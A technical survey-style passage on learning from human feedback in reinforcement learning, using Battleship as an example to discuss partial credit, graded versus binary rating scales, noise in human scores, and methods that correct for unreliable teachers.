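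This potential depends only on what the agent could work out from the grid. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Eck and colleagues similarly used beliefs about hidden states in 2016 to guide an agent that plans a limited number of moves ahead. A person could hardly calculate such numbers while watching a game, but could still try to score a miss by how much it narrows the search.

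According to the review, safe extra rewards do not necessarily speed up learning. With an algorithm like Ford's, which adds up undiscounted rewards from each shot to the end of the game, the extra rewards from shot t onwards sum to −Φ(s_t). The potential is therefore just a baseline like the one described earlier, and at best makes single games less noisy.

### Getting stuck near the goal

Even a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can stop an agent from finding it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross mazes where the route to the goal first leads away from it. An agent got 1 for reaching the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its distance from the goal at the end of the episode. Reaching the goal still earned the most reward, but agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, never reached it in five runs. In one maze,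 they kept going down a corridor that brought them closer to the goal but did not lead there.

Removing the distance penalty did not solve the problem. In the same maze, two methods that learned from success alone each found the goal in only one of five training runs. The method that worked in all five kept the distance reward but had the agent make two attempts from the same start. It rewarded each attempt for ending far from the other's endpoint, and mostly ignored the one closer to the goal unless that attempt had reached the goal. Agents trained this way did not settle at the same dead end. Success was rare in these mazes, so there was good reason to give the agent some extra guidance, but straight-line distance was the wrong measure to base it on.

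An agent can also get stuck without a wall in the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simple policy that chooses one output from a list and has a separate preference for each. Under policy-gradient training, the preference for an output y grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

where π(y) is the probability of the output, r(y) its reward and V the current average reward. A mediocre output that the policy chooses often can therefore grow faster than an excellent one that it rarely tries.

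In their illustration, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts with a 1% probability of the best output, 20% of the mediocre one and 79% of the rest, the average reward is −0.62. The preference for the mediocre output then grows at 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284, and the preference for the best at only 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) ≈ 0.016. If the mediocre output also gets −1, its preference shrinks slightly and only the best output's preference grows.

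Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre output can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start. They assume exact updates and a single situation, and the basic proof also assumes that the outputs have nothing in common. The delay may not occur when the mediocre output resembles the best one, because learning one then also strengthens the other, but it is worse when the two are opposed.

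This suggests that rewarding the two kinds of near miss in Battleship would have different effects. Rewarding a miss beside a fresh hit should do little harm, because firing beside fresh hits is also how the agent sinks ships. Rewarding a miss beside a sunken ship could do more harm, because it encourages the agent to spend shots there instead of searching for the remaining ships.

The formula also suggests how much reward a teacher can give near misses. An output gains probability only if its reward is above the current average, unless it shares features with better outputs. For an agent that fires at random on a board with 60 near-miss squares, the average stays above the near-miss reward as long as that reward is less than +0.45. This is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes each choice has a fixed reward, while the same shot in Battleship can hit or miss. But it suggests that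 a small reward for near misses is unlikely to make a beginning agent settle for them, though it can still reverse the order of two similar shots.

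## Experiments on partial credit and graded scales

The calculations so far assumed a teacher who gives every near miss the same bonus. But people who teach the same task may disagree about which failures are near misses, and a learner may learn more from one person's idea of closeness than from another's. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, tested both possibilities with a card game.

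### How 36 people scored wrong answers

The game, Set, uses cards that vary in four features, the number, shape, colour and fill of their symbols, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are either all the same or all different. Two green cards and a purple one break the rule for colour, for example. Each board in the study had 12 cards and exactly one set, so only one of the 220 possible choices of three cards was correct.

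A wrong choice can be close to correct in two ways. It can include one or two cards from the board's set (overlap), or it can follow the rule for up to three of the four features (rule-fit). A choice can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, two cards from the set and a third that breaks the rule for every feature have an overlap of 2 and a rule-fit of 0, while three cards from outside the set can have an overlap of 0 and a rule-fit of 3.

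Each participant first looked for the set for up to a minute and then saw the solution. A robot pointed at three cards on its own copy of the board, a sound indicated whether they were correct, and the participant typed a score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The researchers did not say how to score wrong choices. The robot kept trying until it found the set, then went on to the next of eight boards. Participants knew the robot was not learning. The researchers had fixed its choices in advance, so everyone scored the same 34 choices, 26 of them wrong.

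Participants gave correct choices an average score of 9.87 and wrong ones 4.20. Every participant gave partial credit, scoring some wrong choices higher than others. On average they used about seven of the ten numbers, and nobody used fewer than four.

To find out what each person was rewarding, the researchers fitted a regression to that person's scores:

$$h=a+w_c\,c+w_f\,f$$

Here h is the score, c is the overlap, f is the rule-fit and a is a constant. The formula explained 84% of the variation in a participant's scores on average, and 61% in the worst case. Only rule-fit had a statistically significant weight for seven participants, only overlap did for nine, and both did for the other 20. Participants' comments in later interviews were consistent with these weights. The three groups are approximate, because a weight can miss significance without being zero, especially with only 34 scores.

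Three invented teachers show how much such rules can differ:

| Choice | Overlap only: 1 + 3c | Rule-fit only: 1 + 2.25f | Both: 1 + 1.5c + 1.125f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap 0, rule-fit 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overlap 2, rule-fit 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Overlap 0, rule-fit 3 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Overlap 2, rule-fit 3 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Correct set | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The first two teachers disagree completely about the second and third rows, although both are consistent and want the robot to find the set.

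### Why some scoring rules trained better

Training a neural network takes far more scores than a person can give in an hour. Georgiou and colleagues therefore used each participant's fitted formula to score 10 million randomly generated examples, each a board and a choice of three cards. They reduced the boards to eight cards, which leaves 56 possible choices. They trained one network per participant to predict the score from the board and the chosen cards. To play, a program used the network to score every possible choice and picked the one with the highest predicted score, much as TAMER does.

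On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, but individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, close to the 48-point maximum for that average, so most networks must have done either very well or very badly.

This is surprising because the correct set scores highest under all the formulas. It is the only choice with an overlap of 3 and the only one with a rule-fit of 4, so any formula with positive weights ranks it first. A player who could calculate any one of these formulas exactly would solve every board, and the formulas differ only in how easily a network can learn them.

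One possible explanation, which the paper does not give, is that rule-fit depends only on the three chosen cards, while overlap depends on where the set is. A network trained on rule-fit can ignore the other five cards and learn to check four features. The program then searches all 56 choices and finds the one that passes every check. A network trained on overlap has to find the set before it can tell how many of the chosen cards belong to it. On an eight-card board, 10 of the 56 choices contain no cards from the set, 30 contain one and 15 contain two. Until the network can solve the board, it can barely distinguish these groups, so the partial credit is much like noise in its training.

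If this is right, people who gave more weight to rule-fit should have trained better networks. The paper does not compare accuracy by those weights, though it does compare it by participants' familiarity with machine learning, AI and Set, none of which made a significant difference. Some of the spread may also be due to chance, since each participant's formula trained only one network.

In Battleship, closeness to a hidden ship is like overlap, except that the agent's grid doesn't contain enough information to calculate that closeness. Credit for following up a hit is more like rule-fit.

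One limitation of these results is that the networks learned from error-free scores produced by formulas, while real scores vary in ways the formulas did not explain. Another is that the teachers could not react to a learner's progress. Also, no network was trained on scores that only separated right from wrong, so the study shows that the kind of partial credit matters, but not that partial credit is better than none. With two-valued scores, about 180,000 of the 10 million examples would still have been correct sets, and a network might have learned from those.

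### GUIDE: scoring with a mouse pointer

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people taught agents live by moving a mouse pointer within a window, which gave every step of the game a score from a continuous range. The program shifted each score back by one or two seconds to allow for human reaction time, then added it to the environment reward. After ten minutes, a network that had learned to imitate the person's scores took over the scoring for another ten.

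Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithms took part. The agents played three video games: bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. The researchers compared GUIDE with DDPG and SAC, two standard algorithms that learned from environment rewards alone, and with an improved version of Deep TAMER that used discrete human feedback.

All the methods did about equally well at bowling. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG, the algorithm it builds on. Averaged over all fifty people, its success rate was also up to 40 percentage points above Deep TAMER's. The maze games give 10 points for reaching the target and take away one point for every step, so an untrained agent rarely gets any sign of progress, and extra scores should help most in these conditions.

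The comparison with DDPG tests the value of a human teacher, not of a fine scale. The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the scale either, because GUIDE has finer scores but also gets one at every step, uses the environment reward and plans ahead. Ignoring the environment reward and not planning handicaps Deep TAMER in a maze, whatever the scale. A version of GUIDE that rounded the pointer's position to good, neutral or bad would have isolated the effect of grading.

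The researchers also replaced the people with a program that rewarded an agent for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. They describe the results as an upper limit for their method because the program's scores had no errors or delay.

### Scores compared with choices between clips

Other researchers have compared scores with preferences, in which the teacher watches two clips and picks the better one. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the teacher instead gives each whole attempt one score from 0 to 10. A network learns a reward function under which attempts with higher scores have higher returns.

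The experiments used four simulated robot tasks, two of running and two of handling objects. A program acted as the teacher and calculated each score from the true return. The method matched or outperformed PEBBLE, a leading preference method, in all four tasks, although PEBBLE got more than three times as many answers. The method also eventually matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

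The saving is smaller than it seems, because the two teachers had to watch about the same amount of play. A score covered a whole attempt, usually 300 steps long, while a preference covered two clips of 50 steps each, so three preferences also covered 300 steps.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of scores to the amount of data they provide. A preference compares only the two clips that the teacher saw together, while a scored attempt can be compared with every other scored attempt, so 300 scored attempts form 44,850 pairs. With only two possible scores, a teacher who marks 150 attempts as good and 150 as bad still gives the learner 22,500 pairs in which one attempt is better than the other, about half as many as with 300 different scores. These pairs are not independent evidence, but the count shows that even two-valued scores share much of the advantage over preferences.

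They also ran a small trial in which real people (two according to one sentence in the paper, four according to another) taught a robot arm to press a button. About 300 scores were enough for good behaviour. To help people score consistently, the program showed each new attempt next to four earlier ones with their scores, and let people correct old scores. The trial compared human teaching with the simulated teacher and with training on the true reward, but did not compare scores with preferences.

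In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people find it easier to score single clips or to choose between two. Twenty participants spent 30 minutes on each task, in random order, watching clips of one or two seconds. Each participant worked with a simulated running cheetah, swimmer or one-legged hopper. They gave about 14 scores a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences, and generally found scoring less demanding.

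For the cheetah and the swimmer, agents trained on scores did about as well as agents trained on preferences, or better. Both methods could also teach the hopper to do a backflip, a task with no environment reward to measure success. People gave more answers per minute when scoring than when comparing, because each score required watching only one clip. Participants could choose only between two scores, good and bad, so grading cannot explain any of the benefits in this study.

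### Changing only the scale

To isolate the effect of grading, researchers have to change the number of possible answers and keep the learner the same. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) came closest to this with graded comparisons. The teacher watches two robot movements and moves a slider towards the better one, further if the difference is large. In the experiments with people, the slider ran from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1, giving the same 21 values as Ford's scale. The alternative had three answers: the first movement, the second, or about equal.

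The learner uses the same model of the teacher for both:

$$\mu=\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{D}+\varepsilon,\ \text{step}\right)$$

Here μ is the teacher's answer, r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two movements, and ε is a random error. D is the difference in reward at which the teacher would push the slider all the way to one end, and answers beyond the ends count as −1 or +1. The function rounds the result to the nearest multiple of the step, which is 0.1 for the slider and 1 for the three-way choice.

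Suppose one movement is better than the other by 0.3 D and the teacher makes no error. The slider shows 0.3, which gives the learner the difference to within one step. With only three possible answers, 0.3 rounds to 0, which shows only that the difference is between −0.5 D and +0.5 D.

In a simulated driving task, the researchers measured how closely the learned weights agreed with the teacher's true weights, with 1 being perfect agreement. After 20 questions chosen to be as informative as possible, the slider raised agreement from 0.77 to 0.86. With random questions, it raised agreement from 0.64 to 0.75. The driving itself improved less, from 97% to 100% of the best possible reward with informative questions and from 94% to 97% with random ones. All these differences were statistically significant, but three answers were nearly enough to find a good way to drive.

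Two experiments with people, with 18 and 14 participants, had a similar result. Participants taught a robot to serve a drink the way they liked, answering ten questions with each method. The preferences the learner inferred from the slider predicted the same person's answers to ten new questions significantly better. In the main test, participants also answered the new questions with the slider, which may have given it some advantage.

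But when participants watched the movement the robot had chosen for them, they did not rate the slider's results significantly higher. The three-way choice did slightly better with random questions, and the slider did slightly better with informative ones. Participants also found the three-way choice easier to use and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

One reason may be that the robot only had to pick the best of 120 prepared movements. A more accurate reward function improves the robot's behaviour only if it changes which movement ranks first. Similarly, learning exactly how much a teacher values a near miss improves a Battleship agent's play only if it changes where the agent fires.

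White and colleagues also varied the number of levels on their scale, in tests separate from the one with twenty people. With a simulated teacher and a walking robot, more levels improved performance, and the method beat learning from preferences when the scale had five or six levels. With a four-legged robot, more levels made performance worse, and the method beat learning from preferences when the scale had two or three. One of the researchers also scored the running cheetah on scales with two to eight levels, training three agents on each. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight.

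The researchers suggest that people find it hard to give each of eight levels a clear meaning and to use them consistently. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three training runs per scale and a single teacher who had helped design the method. This difficulty also cannot explain the results for the four-legged robot, because the simulated teacher followed a fixed rule and made no mistakes. The researchers suspect that those results came from the way they divided the range of returns into evenly spaced levels.

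### When the learner can't use a fine scale

The learning algorithm may also be part of the problem. White's method predicts the return of each clip and rescales it to a number R between 0 and 1. It divides this range into bands, one for each level, and calculates the probability that the teacher will choose level i:

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

B are the boundaries between the bands, and k determines how sharply the probability falls outside a band. The numerator is largest when R is halfway between the two boundaries of level i. Training therefore pulls the predicted returns of all clips with the same score towards the middle of their band, even if some of those clips are better than others.

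*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) proves that, because of this pull, the method can reject the teacher's true reward function even if the teacher makes no errors. The paper's alternative, R4, uses only the order of the levels. In each training step, it takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalizes the mean squared difference between rank and level. If three clips have levels 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. With scores of +0.9 for hits, −0.1 for near misses and −0.6 for shots into open water, R4 would learn that near misses rank second, but the sizes of the gaps between scores would not affect what it learns.

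The paper compares R4 with White's method and three preference methods, including PEBBLE, on six simulated robot tasks with a program as the teacher. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three tasks and reached a significantly higher final return in four. Each method got the same number of answers from the teacher, although a preference requires watching two clips. When the researchers varied the number of levels in the rating scale, R4's performance stayed stable while White's method performed worse. This suggests that a fine scale can hurt performance because of the algorithm, even when the teacher uses the scale correctly.

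Eight people also scored clips for R4 in one or both of two tasks, and could choose how many levels to use. The instructions allowed as few as two, but they used between 4 and 12. R4 and White's method then learned from the same scores. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, R4's average return was −27.7, compared with −44.6 for White's method. With the hopping robot, it was 1,410 compared with 724. Both differences were significant. Because the scores were the same, R4's better results came from how it learned from them, not from a finer scale.

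R4 uses only the order of the scores, but a learner can also use the distance between them. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their method turns each pair of scores into a probability that the higher-scored attempt is really better:

$$p=1-\frac{1}{2(d+2)^2}$$

where d is the difference between the scores. For a difference of 5 points, p is 0.99, and for half a point it is 0.92. The paper describes this probability as approaching 0.5 when the scores are similar, but with the constant of 2 that the researchers used in every experiment, it cannot fall below 0.875 for the higher-scored attempt. The size of the difference therefore has only a modest effect.

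Even so, using these probabilities seemed to help when the simulated teacher made random errors of about 0.6 points. Agents trained this way did better in both tasks tested than agents that treated every higher score as certainly better. With errors of about 0.9 points, they did better at pressing a button but not at running. The researchers ran each test only three times, so small differences could be due to chance.

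### Which results isolate grading

Wilde's comparison and White's tests with different numbers of levels isolate the effect of a finer scale. Liu's test isolates only the effect of using the differences between graded scores that a teacher has already given. The main comparisons for GUIDE, for whole-attempt scores and for R4 change the learner, the kind of question or both, so they do not isolate the effect of grading. Georgiou's experiment compares different ways of giving partial credit.

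The tests that isolate grading suggest that extra levels can help a learner estimate what a teacher wants but do not consistently improve the learner's behaviour. The evidence from real people is especially limited. It comes from 32 participants, whose ratings of the robot's behaviour showed no significant difference, and one researcher, who scored a simulated running cheetah. These people judged clips or pairs of clips, not single moves in a game with near misses. In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared two-valued scores with scores from 0 to 10.

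Another test could use the participants' scores published with R4. Anyone could merge each person's levels into two and train the same learner again. If performance stayed the same, the extra levels had added little. The test would be imperfect because a person with only two buttons may draw the line between good and bad in a different place from a researcher who merges the scores later.

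## Random error in human scores

Merging neighbouring levels of a scale loses little if people choose between those levels mostly by chance. Suppose a teacher scores a near miss 0.0 in one game and −0.2 in the next, though their opinion of near misses hasn't changed. The difference is random error, or noise, which carries no information about what the teacher wants.

We can measure it by having one person score the same move twice. If each score is the person's usual score for that move plus an independent error of typical size σ, subtracting one score from the other removes the usual score and leaves the two errors. The error is therefore

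$$\sigma=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(d)}{\sqrt 2}$$

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if a teacher scores four shots twice and the scores change by +0.3, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.42 and σ is 0.3.

### Ninety people score the same clips twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watch 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement of a robot arm trying to press a button. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, but nobody told the participants, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. Half the participants marked each movement good or bad, and the other half gave it a whole number from 0 to 10.

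The table compares how often people agreed with themselves to how often they would have if they had picked answers at random, with each answer equally likely.

| Type of score | Agreement with own earlier score | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0–10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score are about equally consistent if we ignore differences of up to two points. The graded scores look slightly better after allowing for chance, because 77.7% is further above its chance level of 40% than 76.3% is above 50%. The real chance levels are probably higher than those in the table, since people do not use all answers equally often. Someone who randomly marks 80% of clips as good would agree with themselves 68% of the time.

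But an allowance of two points is generous, because it corresponds to 0.4 on Ford's scale, four times the gap between a near miss (0.0) and a plain miss (−0.1).

We can also estimate the size of the error from these percentages. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the rate of exact agreement implies a σ of about 1.1 points, and the rate of agreement within two points implies about 1.45. On Ford's scale, these are about 0.22 and 0.29, so the error of 0.3 in the earlier calculations was realistic. The two estimates differ because large disagreements were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Some participants may have been much less careful than others, or most may have made occasional mistakes.

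Simulated teachers usually don't make slips such as clicking the wrong button. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a typical method, which adds normally distributed noise to each rating to imitate a person who confuses neighbouring levels. The paper acknowledges that this may underestimate human error, because real people also make such slips.

Some of the change between the two halves was systematic, so averaging more scores would not remove it. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average score changed by more than 0.5 points on the 0–10 scale or 0.05 on the two-button scale, and 48 of those 74 gave higher scores in the second half. Random changes would explain some of these shifts. A typical participant with two buttons changed 24 labels out of 100, and if those changes had gone in random directions, the average would have moved by more than 0.05 about 30% of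 the time. It moved that far for 33 of the 45 people who used two buttons, or 73%. After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant change in the scores of 27 people who used the 0–10 scale and 15 who used two buttons.

Scores also varied between people. On average, a participant using the 0–10 scale scored significantly differently from 84% of the others using it, compared with 58% among those using two buttons. A finer scale lets people's scoring habits show more and makes small differences easier to detect.

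Despite the extra variation in graded scores, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of score correlated with any of three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate: the action value, the rank of the action and its advantage. Grading all 200 clips took about 30 minutes, compared with 29 for the other kind of scoring.

### STEADY: turning graded scores into weighted labels

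Yu and colleagues then designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), which processes graded scores as they arrive:

1. It sorts the first 20 scores into a positive group, above their average, and a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups, and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.
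3. It gives the score a weight that depends on where the score lies within its group.
4. If the score is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, it normally swaps the lowest positive score and the highest negative one between the groups, to reduce their overlap.

The learner then receives the weight, with a plus or minus sign for the group, instead of the original score. The weight is

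$$w=1\pm\left|\int_{\mu'}^{\mu}\varphi(x)\,dx\right|+\left|\int_{\mu}^{h}\varphi(x)\,dx\right|$$

Here h is the score, φ is the distribution of scores in its group, μ is that group's average and μ′ is the other group's average. The sign is plus if h and μ′ lie on opposite sides of μ, and minus if they lie on the same side.

For example, suppose the positive scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores average 3. A 9 gets a weight of 1 + 0.50 + 0.34 = 1.84, while a 7 gets 1 − 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. But a 6 in the positive group gets 0.98, more than the 7 even though it is closer to the negative group, which seems unintended.

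To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's scores and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They also trained agents on the same graded scores processed in simpler ways. Returns could range from −50 to 14.

| Alternative to STEADY | STEADY's average lead |
|---|---|
| Two-valued scores | 4.22 |
| Graded scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Graded scores, positive if above 5 | 4.99 |
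| Graded scores, positive if above the recent average | 6.07 |

All four differences were significant. The first two rows used the same learner and differed only in the scale. The learner did about 0.9 points worse with plain graded scores than with two-valued ones, but Yu and colleagues do not report whether that difference was significant. So the finer scale did not help this learner until STEADY processed the scores.

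It is unclear how much of STEADY's advantage came from reducing random error, because the filter also finds each person's boundary between good and bad. This helps with a teacher who rarely scores below 6. The comparison covers one simple task, so the gain may differ in a game like Battleship.

### What an error of 0.3 costs

How many scores does a learner need before it can tell two kinds of shot apart? For a difference of δ between the teacher's usual scores, the standard approximation is

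$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where n is the number of scores for each kind of shot. We use the same z values as for the win rates and an error of σ = 0.3.

| Shots to tell apart | Difference | Scores of each kind | Correct order from one score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at +1.0, miss at −0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Near miss at −0.1, plain miss at −0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 88% |
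| Near miss at +0.2, plain miss at −0.1 | 0.3 | 16 | 76% |
| Near miss at 0.0, plain miss at −0.1 | 0.1 | 140 | 59% |

The number of scores needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the ratio of the error to the difference, so random error hides the smallest differences first. Ford's slight bonus for near misses belongs in the last row of the table. In that study, each participant taught for one game, which had about 75 misses. If half were near misses, collecting 140 scores for each kind of miss would take nearly four games. On a board with 60 near-miss squares, it would take at least seven games because plain misses are so rare.

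The learner can benefit from less certainty than this. With ten scores of each kind, it would order even the last pair correctly 77% of the time, and with thirty, 90% of the time. A larger gap would help more than extra games, but a large bonus for near misses can make the agent prefer the wrong shots.

Random error affects two-valued scores too. Suppose the same teacher judges shots with the same error but can only press "good" or "bad". If the teacher's boundary between the two is exactly halfway between near misses and plain misses, the learner needs about 220 labels of each kind instead of 140. If the boundary is at +0.45, roughly halfway between a miss and a hit, the learner needs about 670. A graded scale therefore has a modest advantage over a two-valued score with a well-chosen boundary, and a larger one when nobody knows in advance which distinction will matter.

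Real judgements seem to follow the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from language models and said whether one was much better, slightly better or about the same. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.4). The researchers left slight preferences out of their main tests because of the lower agreement, which reduced 673 preferences to 291.

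The experiment with people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* is more encouraging. Agents trained on about 100 human ratings per participant did only slightly worse than agents trained on error-free simulated ratings. However, some participants assigned a rating level to only one clip. R4 would reuse that clip at every training step, so a mistake in its rating would keep affecting the result.

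### Picking the highest estimate

Random error does more harm when a learner compares many moves and picks the one with the highest estimate, as TAMER does. The chosen move tends to be one whose score was too high by chance, which is called selection error.

Suppose all 100 shots on an unmarked Battleship grid are equally good, with a true score of 0, and the learner has one human score for each. The scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top-scoring shot appears to be worth about 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. With only ten shots to choose from, it would appear to be worth about 0.46. With 100 shots and nine scores for each, averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and the overestimate to about 0.25.

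If the shots are equally good, the choice does no harm. But if one is truly better by 0.3, it would get the highest single score only about 8% of the time. That is better than picking at random, but the learner would still usually miss it.

A teacher who keeps scoring corrects part of this error. When the agent plays the overrated shot again, the new score is lower on average, so the estimate falls. But an agent that always picks the shot with the highest estimate may never retry a good shot that got a low score by chance, so it has to try other shots occasionally. Judging shots by shared features, such as whether they touch a fresh hit, also helps because the agent then combines many scores into a few estimates. A researcher should measure how good the chosen shot is with new scores, not the ones that led the agent to choose it.

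### Averaging repeated scores

Averaging n scores for the same move reduces the error from σ to σ/√n, so four scores halve it and nine reduce it from 0.3 to 0.1. The scores can come from one person or several, as long as their errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether this is true of the ratings used to train language models. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Fifteen points corresponds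 to 0.3 on Ford's scale.

These errors may not cancel out. Less consistent raters also rated the requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so adding more of their ratings could pull the average down. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a model trained on the ratings.

### Estimating how reliable each teacher is

A learner can give less weight to scores from teachers who make more errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to estimate each teacher's consistency, C, instead of requiring the designer to supply it.

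The method alternates between two estimates. It starts with C = 0.5, which means that the labels count for nothing, and takes the probability that a move is best from the agent's own policy. Then it revises C to match how often the teacher seems to have been correct:

$$C\leftarrow\frac{P_1\,n^{+}+P_0\,n^{-}}{n^{+}+n^{-}}$$

P₁ is the probability that the move is best, P₀ is the probability that it isn't, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels. If P₁ is 0.9 and the teacher has given three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, C becomes (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.70. The learner uses the new C to recalculate P₁ and repeats both steps. It then averages the results over the situations it meets.

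The learner combines teachers by multiplying their evidence. A "right" label from a teacher with a C of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a move is best by 9, while one from a teacher with a C of 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.5. If a teacher has a C of 0.2, the label divides the odds by 4, so this teacher is as informative as one with a C of 0.8, despite usually being wrong.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher commented on a fifth of the moves. The estimates of C approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than both an agent without teachers and one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every teacher. In tests with a single teacher, wrongly assuming a C of 0.8 severely reduced performance.

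The method works only if the agent already has some information about which moves are good. Otherwise it can't distinguish a reliable teacher from one who always says the opposite. This could cause a problem for an agent like Ford's, which had a settled policy before anyone taught it. If a teacher objected to its habit of shooting beside sunken ships, the agent might at first treat the teacher as unreliable.

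The method also assumes that a teacher is equally reliable in every situation. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which would help when a teacher is good at following up hits but poor at judging shots into open water.

### Correcting for known error rates

When the error rates are known, the learner can adjust the rewards directly. Suppose a teacher marks shots as good (+1) or bad (−1), but calls 10% of good shots bad and 30% of bad shots good. Good shots then average +0.8 and bad shots −0.4. The errors shrink the gap from 2 to 1.2 and add 0.2 to every shot. Good shots still average higher than bad ones, but the extra 0.2 makes long games look better than they should.

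Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average is correct:

$$\hat r(r_+)=\frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad \hat r(r_-)=\frac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

Here r₊ and r₋ are the two possible rewards, e₊ is the probability that the teacher calls a good shot bad, and e₋ is the probability that the teacher calls a bad shot good. In our example, the learner counts "good" as +1.33 and "bad" as −2. A "bad" counts for more because it is stronger evidence when it comes from a lenient teacher. Good shots now average 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = +1, and bad shots average 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1, as they should.

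For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward, then divides by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses this version for automatic checkers that sometimes misjudge an answer.

The correction makes the average reward right but does not reduce the random variation. In our example, it widens the gap between the average rewards for good and bad shots from 1.2 to 2, but the standard deviation of the rewards for good shots rises in proportion, from 0.6 to 1.0. The learner still needs more data than with a perfect teacher. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the data one algorithm needs, which in this example is about 2.8 times as much. If the two error rates add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the formula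 divides by zero.

They also tested the method on five Atari games, with agents that estimated the error rates themselves. Average scores improved by 85% with a noise level of 0.1 and by 81% with 0.3, compared with using the noisy rewards directly. At the higher noise level, the score rose more than fourfold in one game but fell from 409 to 262 in another. The researchers normally trained only three agents for each result.

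A graded scale makes the correction much harder. The learner needs a matrix C (not the consistency in Advise) that gives the probability of every observed score for every true one, and the surrogate rewards are

$$\hat{\mathbf R}=\mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf R$$

where **R** lists the true reward values. For Ford's 21 scores, this matrix has 420 independent probabilities, far too many to estimate from one participant's 95 scores. Merging the scores into three levels would leave six. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to continuous rewards by dividing their range into equal intervals, but it still has to learn how often a reward moves from one interval to another.

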